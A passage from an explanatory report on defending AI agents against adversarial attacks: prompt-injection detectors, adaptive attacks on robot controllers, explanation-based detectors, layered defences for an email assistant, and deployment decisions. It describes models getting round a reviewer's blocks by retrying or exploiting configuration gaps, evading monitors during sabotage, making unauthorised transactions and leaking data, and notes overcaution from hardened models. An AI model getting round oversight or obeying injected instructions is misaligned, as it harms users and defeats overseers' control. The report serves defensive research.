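The results also depend heavily on the test data. Attention Tracker achieved a perfect AUROC on all six models in Qin and colleagues' tests, but only 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma in Gupta and Tembey's. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Gupta and Tembey hid many of their attacks in realistic support tickets, logs and code. They strengthened some attacks until these worked on the models, but the attacker never saw a detector's scores. The ranking of the five signals could change completely if the attacker had access to those scores.

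Even when a model recognises an attack internally, it may still behave unsafely. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which the model had read an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not act to avoid it.

### When avoiding detection weakens the attack

An attacker can often fool a probe without weakening the attack, because the attack may not depend on the values the probe reads. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) tested a detector whose signal is more closely tied to the damage the attack causes.

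In one study, researchers examined robot controllers that predict a short stretch of future camera images, in compressed form, before acting. The attacker slightly alters the current camera image to corrupt this prediction. The researchers measured the effect as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack, so 0 means no change.

The controller predicts by starting with random noise and using a denoising network to remove it step by step. The detector feeds the finished prediction back into this network and measures how much the network would still change it. The network was trained on natural image sequences, so a natural prediction needs little correction and a corrupted one usually needs more.

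The adaptive attacker minimised

*L* = −(effect) + λ × (detector score)

where a higher λ puts more weight on avoiding detection.

| λ | AUROC | Detector score | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.562 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.407 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.345 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.337 | 0.064 |

Avoiding detection reduced the attack's effect from 0.279 to 0.064. The attacker faces a conflict here because corrupting the prediction makes it less natural, which is what the detector measures. An attacker who wants a model to obey an injection faces no such conflict with a probe if another pattern of internal values leads to the same action.

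The figures reported by Chen and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the defence holds against adaptive attackers. At an AUROC of 0.31, the detector usually rated corrupted predictions as more natural than clean ones, yet the attack kept more than half of its effect. Clean predictions scored about 0.369, between the scores in the second and third rows. Interpolating between those rows suggests that an attacker could match the clean score, and leave the detector no better than chance, with an effect of about 0.19, two-thirds of the original.

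The adaptive test covered four simulated tasks and did not measure whether the remaining corruption would make a robot fail. On the controller used in that test, a strong attack on the prediction lowered task success only from 97.8 to 96.6 per cent, because new camera images kept correcting the robot's errors. On another controller, which chose actions by comparing predicted futures, a small alteration to the image reduced success from 55 to 5 per cent in 20 runs of one task. In further runs at a higher attack strength, success was zero when the attacker altered only the images used to carry out the chosen action, and 60 per cent when the attacker altered only those used to compare futures. This suggests that most of the harm did not come from the comparison.

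An alarm that stops the robot also gives attackers a new target. In a larger test, a safety gate based on the denoising network had an AUROC of 0.771, and attacks lowered effective task success by 18 to 39 percentage points.

### Detectors for reinforcement learning agents

Most evidence on detectors for control policies concerns methods based on ideas developed for image classifiers. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) calculated SHAP values for a classifier's internal layers and trained a second network to distinguish the patterns produced by normal images from those produced by manipulated ones.

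In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) used explanations to detect attacks on a simulated drone that steered around obstacles with a depth camera. Altered images reduced the share of courses it completed from 97 to 35 per cent. One detector used a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the drone's speed and turn rate, and classified 80 per cent of cases correctly. A second used the SHAP values of an internal layer over ten time steps. It classified 91 per cent of cases correctly and was fast enough to run during flight.

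Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, so we cannot tell from these figures how often the detectors would interrupt a normal flight. The attacks also all came from one standard gradient method. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning could look for alterations that crash the drone but leave the SHAP values normal. SA-RL attackers learn from the agent's losses, and this attacker could similarly learn from the detector's score by including it in its reward.

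*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SHINE, a method that uses explanations to protect a trained agent from backdoor triggers. In their 2025 survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues still list explainability as a need for future research. Researchers have tested probes on language models against adaptive attacks, but few such tests exist for control policies, so a detector's accuracy on a fixed attack may not hold against attackers who adapt to it.

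### Attacks on the explanations themselves

An attacker may also target an explanation. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that the owner of a biased model could hide the bias from LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The owner can add a component that detects these inputs and returns unbiased outputs for them, while the model stays biased on real cases. An investigator who received an agent from an untrusted supplier could be misled in the same way, so explanations are worth checking against the agent's behaviour on real inputs.

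*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack meant to change the explanation for an image classifier's prediction without changing the predicted class. The attacker alters the input image but not the model, and needs only the classifier's predictions and explanations. The attack finds the class with the second-highest predicted probability, takes the most influential parts of an image from that class, and blends them faintly into the original.

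The attack worked much better on a vision transformer than on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. At one low blending strength, it changed the transformer's SHAP explanations by 72 per cent on average, compared with 32 per cent for random noise. The transformer's confidence changed by only about 1 percentage point. On ResNet-18, the attack changed explanations by 38 per cent and noise by 35 per cent. With fewer altered pixels, noise had the larger effect.

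The ResNet-18 results suggest that even without an attacker, ordinary camera noise could shift an explanation enough to cause false alarms. However, the experiments do not show that attackers can evade a SHAP detector, which would require changing the agent's action while keeping its explanation normal. Pesce and colleagues instead changed the explanation and kept the action the same.

### Finding out why an agent lost

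Investigators can often avoid these problems by changing a suspected cause and observing the result. In the game where a blocker beat a runner by lying on the ground, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner throughout. This helped against the attack but hurt ordinary play. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes later work that compared lost and won games to find when the blocker's movements misled the runner most. A developer could then hide the blocker's position only at those moments, so the runner could use it the rest of the time.

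KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show how much an investigator can learn from such methods. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was useless as a warning because it usually fell too late. Wang and colleagues therefore went back through lost games to find the last position in which KataGo could still have won, and let it search longer from there. In 8 of 10 positions lost at 1,600 visits, raising the search to 500,000 visits produced a winning move. But in five positions lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion, which ruled out extra search as a practical fix.

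A Go expert on the team also examined ten games that the attacker had lost. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring or was one correct move from doing so, but played elsewhere. In the other six, KataGo escaped with moves that were usually consistent with routine play. A win by KataGo is therefore weak evidence that it detected the threat.

The researchers looked for the cause inside the network by building pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. One position in each pair had a complete ring of stones, and the other had a ring with a gap. The change barely affected the score, the best next move or which groups would survive, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

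They then compared the network's internal values. Each layer has 256 channels, each holding one value for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was complete. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on cyclic positions. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels showed nothing unusual.

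These channels react to rings, but they may not cause the mistake. Differences between the original and retrained networks started to grow several layers earlier, so layer 26 may only reflect an error made before it. Wang and colleagues suggest studying the channels further and perhaps intervening on them. They did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's play improved, a test that could show whether the channels cause the mistake or only reflect it.

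## Combining defences and deciding whether to deploy an agent

Every defence has gaps, so the owner of an agent usually needs several defences. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's view that resisting prompt injection will require defences at every layer, from the model and the application to the hardware.

The email assistant in the earlier threat model reads and searches an inbox, sends mail, opens links and keeps notes between sessions. An attacker can send it several emails and practise on an account on the same service. The owner can choose defences in order, starting with those that work no matter how persuasive the attacker's text is.

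### Layers for the email assistant

The owner should first remove permissions, because an injection can't use a tool the assistant doesn't have. Kim and colleagues list seven features of an agent that trade security for flexibility: the outside data it accepts, the sensitive data it can reach, who sets its sequence of steps, and its possible actions, memory, tools and user interface. The email assistant is near the flexible end on most of them. If users mainly want summaries and replies, the assistant can save drafts for them to send and doesn't need to open links. The owner can also keep login codes and password reset emails out of the assistant's search, since an attacker who obtains one may be able to take over the user's other accounts.

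If users need the assistant to send mail, the owner should limit what untrusted text can trigger. Software outside the model can require each recipient's address to come from the user's request or address book, as CaMeL does by tracking the source of every value. Under this rule alone, instructions in an email could still make the assistant send copies to all the user's contacts, so a second rule should allow only the recipients the user asked for. Notes based on outside mail should stay marked as untrusted.

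These limits don't prevent a false summary, because writing one requires no tool call. A hardened model makes false summaries less likely and reduces the number of attacks that the other layers have to stop. Most owners can't train their own model, but they can choose one carefully. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far more often than three open-weight models.

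Detectors come next, to catch some of the attacks that get past the earlier defences. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so an alarm should lead to a closer check or a request for approval while the assistant continues with unrelated work. OpenAI monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It also found that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, so monitoring can't replace limits on tools.

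The user should confirm actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a file to a new address. OpenAI tested a written policy that tells its models when to ask for approval. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but it leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5 per cent) as without it (4.3 per cent).

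In that test, the model decided when to ask the user for approval. An injection that causes a model to send a file might also cause it to skip that step. Ordinary code should therefore trigger the request and show the real recipient and attachment, without relying on the model's description. A short delay before each message is sent would also give the user time to cancel it.

Finally, the owner should log the source of each text the assistant reads, every tool call and every blocked attempt. Staff need a way to withdraw the assistant's access, delete notes that came from a malicious email and warn anyone who received a message from it. They should be careful with automatic shutdowns, which an attacker could trigger on purpose. In an example in *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026), contradictory text in a log causes a security agent to enter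 a safety mode that blocks unknown connections and disrupts a service. For the email assistant, suspending only the send tool would do less damage than a full shutdown.

The table gives the main costs of each layer.

| Layer | Effect on ordinary work | Delay | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Users send drafts and open links themselves | A few seconds per message | Almost none |
| Limits on untrusted data | Some legitimate requests fail or need approval | Extra model calls, about 15 times as many in one test of Progent | Writing rules; CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens |
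| Hardened model | Possible overcaution with harmless commands in text | Depends on the model | Possibly a higher price per request |
| Detectors | False alarms | One or more checks per text | Computing for every text, and staff to review alarms |
| Confirmation | Interruptions, and users who approve without reading | Until the user answers | The user's time |
| Logs and response | Little, unless staff suspend a tool | Little | Storage, staff on call and protection for logs full of private mail |

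Google uses several layers of defence to protect Gemini in Workspace, its office software, where attacks can arrive in emails, documents and calendar invitations. These defences need maintenance, and in a later post Google describes a continuing search for new attacks, partly by specialist teams who simulate attackers.

### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of a set of attacks and the model obeys 4 per cent. If the two failures were independent, the share of attacks that got past both would be

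0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

The two failure rates don't show how often both defences fail on the same attack. Out of 1,000 attacks, the detector misses 50 and the model obeys 40. The share of attacks that succeed could be anywhere from zero, if the detector catches all 40 that the model obeys, to 4 per cent, if it misses all 40. That upper figure is 20 times the 0.2 per cent expected if the failures were independent.

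Some overlap is likely because attacks vary in quality. In the invented example below, the two failures are independent within each kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Number | Detector misses | Model obeys | Expected to pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 900 | 9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Subtle | 100 | 41 | 31 | 12.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 12.8 |

The joint failure rate is about 1.3 per cent, more than six times the estimate that assumes the layers fail independently. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks succeeds 12.7 per cent of the time, above the 4 per cent maximum, which applies only to the original mixture of attacks. An attacker who searches for text that defeats both layers, as Zhan and colleagues did by combining the two goals in one loss, could succeed even more often.

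Studies of real systems have found evidence of this kind of overlap. Two of the five internal signals Gupta and Tembey compared were better at detecting attacks the model would have resisted anyway than attacks that would have succeeded. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker was better than the others at making an unwanted tool call look like a source of data for the user's task. Such an injection could get past a filter for the same reason it works on the model.

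An extra layer of defence can add less protection than its own test suggests if it stops the same attacks as the existing layers. According to VentureBeat, safeguards lowered the rate at which attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, a drop of only about a quarter. These figures can't show whether the drop was small because the safeguards overlapped with other defences or because they were weak.

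One layer can also change how another behaves. In OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain risky commands and can block them. Just after this reviewer blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5 per cent of runs, usually by retrying something similar. In 0.3 per cent of runs, it exploited gaps in the reviewer's configuration. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. Testing the reviewer alone would not have revealed this problem.

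The owner therefore has to test the whole system. Testers should give the attacker's search a partial score for each layer an attack gets past. They can then switch off one layer at a time and repeat the search to measure what that layer contributes.

Owners should also measure utility on the whole system. If three layers each block 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, together they could block anything from 5 per cent, if they all block the same tasks, to 15 per cent, if they all block different ones. Overlap between layers therefore reduces the number of ordinary tasks lost.

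### Whether to keep a defence secret

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of hiding whether a model has a defence. They tested nine attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models. The attacker could not query the target and had to develop each altered image on a substitute model.

Attacks generally worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table gives the target's error rate under one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

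| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An owner who openly uses a defended model should expect the attacker to choose a defended substitute, which gives an error rate of 36.41 per cent. An owner who keeps the choice secret can sometimes use an undefended model, which makes fewer mistakes when the attacker has prepared for a defended one. If the owner does this with probability *q*, the attacker gains nothing from choosing one substitute over the other when

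58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07 per cent. Secrecy is worth 0.34 percentage points.

Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of nine attacks and two image sets, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

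The same experiments provide a stronger reason to test as if nothing were secret. On CIFAR-10, the best attack developed on undefended substitute models raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack developed on a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points. A tester who assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the defence would therefore have underestimated the damage by a factor of 3.7. This difference is far larger than any benefit Fenaux and colleagues found from secrecy.

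Their result may not apply to the email assistant, whose attacker can practise on a real account and observe how the defences respond. Hiding other details can still slow an attacker down. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, the target resisted in 61 per cent of scenarios when the attacker could read the target's reasoning and in 73 per cent when it could not. Attacks on MELON also succeeded more often when the attacker had a description of the defence.

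An owner can reasonably hide the model's reasoning, the detector's thresholds and the exact markers around untrusted text, since this takes little effort. But the owner may not find out if an attacker learns these details, so testers should have all of them.

### What a safety claim should report

A credible claim that an agent resists attacks should include the attackers' success rate at several different attempt counts. It should also cover who or what the attacker was, what knowledge and resources it had, and whether the developer used the same attacker in training. Some of the attacks should come from a source that played no part in training. The claim should also include the utility of the same version of the system and a list of the safeguards that were on.

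The table applies these criteria to three sets of results from late 2026. OpenAI published the first two, and Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the third.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-6 Astra, September | Gemini 4 Argon, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's success | 3.77% per attempt | 0.21% per attempt in OpenAI's test; 8.5% within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's | 13% of scenarios within 150 evaluations; 34% within 320 |
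| Attacker | GPT-Red, which also supplied training attacks | GPT-Red; people in Gray Swan's public contests | 16 copies of Gemini 4 Argon, plus several other models for comparison |
| Held-out attacks | Stronger attacks by GPT-Red; an older human contest | Gray Swan's collection | A new search for each scenario |
| Utility | Described as unaffected, without figures | No figure beside the attack results | Not measured |
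| Safeguards | Off | On in Gray Swan's test | Off |

The success rates can't be used to rank the three models, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts all differ. They also don't measure the risk in normal use, as TechRepublic points out about the GPT-5.6 figures, which count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments.

Kurakin and colleagues give the most useful account of attempts and attacker strength, although most of their attackers' goals were harmless. Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra has the advantage of outside attackers, but its attacks came from contests in the first half of 2026, before the model's release, so the test was static. OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards on in the same comparison. If they were off, some of GPT-6 Astra's improvement may have come from its safeguards.

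All three reports lack a utility figure that a buyer could compare with the attack results. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 is better laid out in one respect, because it separates results by type of interface, number of attempts and safeguards.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what a developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different safeguards. The safeguards differ on dangerous uses in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but a buyer should still check which form any test result applies to.

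Independent tests can fill some of the gaps. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for many developers' models and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent. The published totals don't separate jailbreaks from prompt injections, so they are a poor estimate of the risk to an inbox.

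### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning advises developers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. It suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface. In January 2025 NIST's AI safety institute reported that, in tests, new attacks written for one agent raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent. In early 2026 NIST asked the public for advice on securing agents and began an initiative on standards for them.

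In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. It recommends denying a model access to privileged tools while the model processes an outsider's email, and monitoring failed tool calls, which can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

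OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications includes a case much like the email assistant. A tool installed to summarise mail can also send it, and a malicious email makes the assistant forward private messages. OWASP recommends using a tool that can only read mail, giving it read-only permission on the account, and having the user review and send each draft. Kurakin and colleagues cite OWASP's newer list, from August 2026, when they describe prompt injection as one of the top security risks for agents.

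This advice supports limiting an agent's tools before adding detectors. But neither the NIST taxonomy nor the British article sets a maximum acceptable attack success rate, so each owner has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Deciding whether to deploy

If an assistant saves work worth *B* per user each year and a successful attack costs *L*, it is worth using only if the yearly chance of a successful attack is below *B*/*L*. For example, if an assistant that sends mail saves $1,000 and a theft of private mail costs $50,000, the limit is 1,000/50,000, or 2 per cent. An owner would struggle to show that the risk is that low, because no test covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

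If the owner removes every route by which the assistant could send data out, the assistant saves less work, worth say $800, but the worst likely result is a misleading summary or draft that costs $2,000. The limit therefore rises to 40 per cent. In this example, removing permissions strengthens the case for deployment more than any plausible improvement in a detector.

An average risk also doesn't show whether attacks will hit users separately or all at once. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it to every user of the same assistant. If each of a company's 1,000 users has a 2 per cent yearly risk of theft, that could mean about 20 separate thefts a year, or a theft from every user in one year out of 50. The owner should check whether the company could survive a theft from every user.

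A sensible first release of the email assistant would summarise mail and write drafts. The owner could later let it send messages to recipients the user has named, if tests of the whole system support the change. An assistant that acts unsupervised on any request it finds in the inbox is much harder to justify, because its task requires it to follow instructions from outsiders. According to the British guidance, a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

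The decision also needs regular review. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. An owner who switches models can't rely on tests of the old one. The owner should repeat the tests after any change to the model, tools or rules, and keep the previous version available in case the new one does worse.
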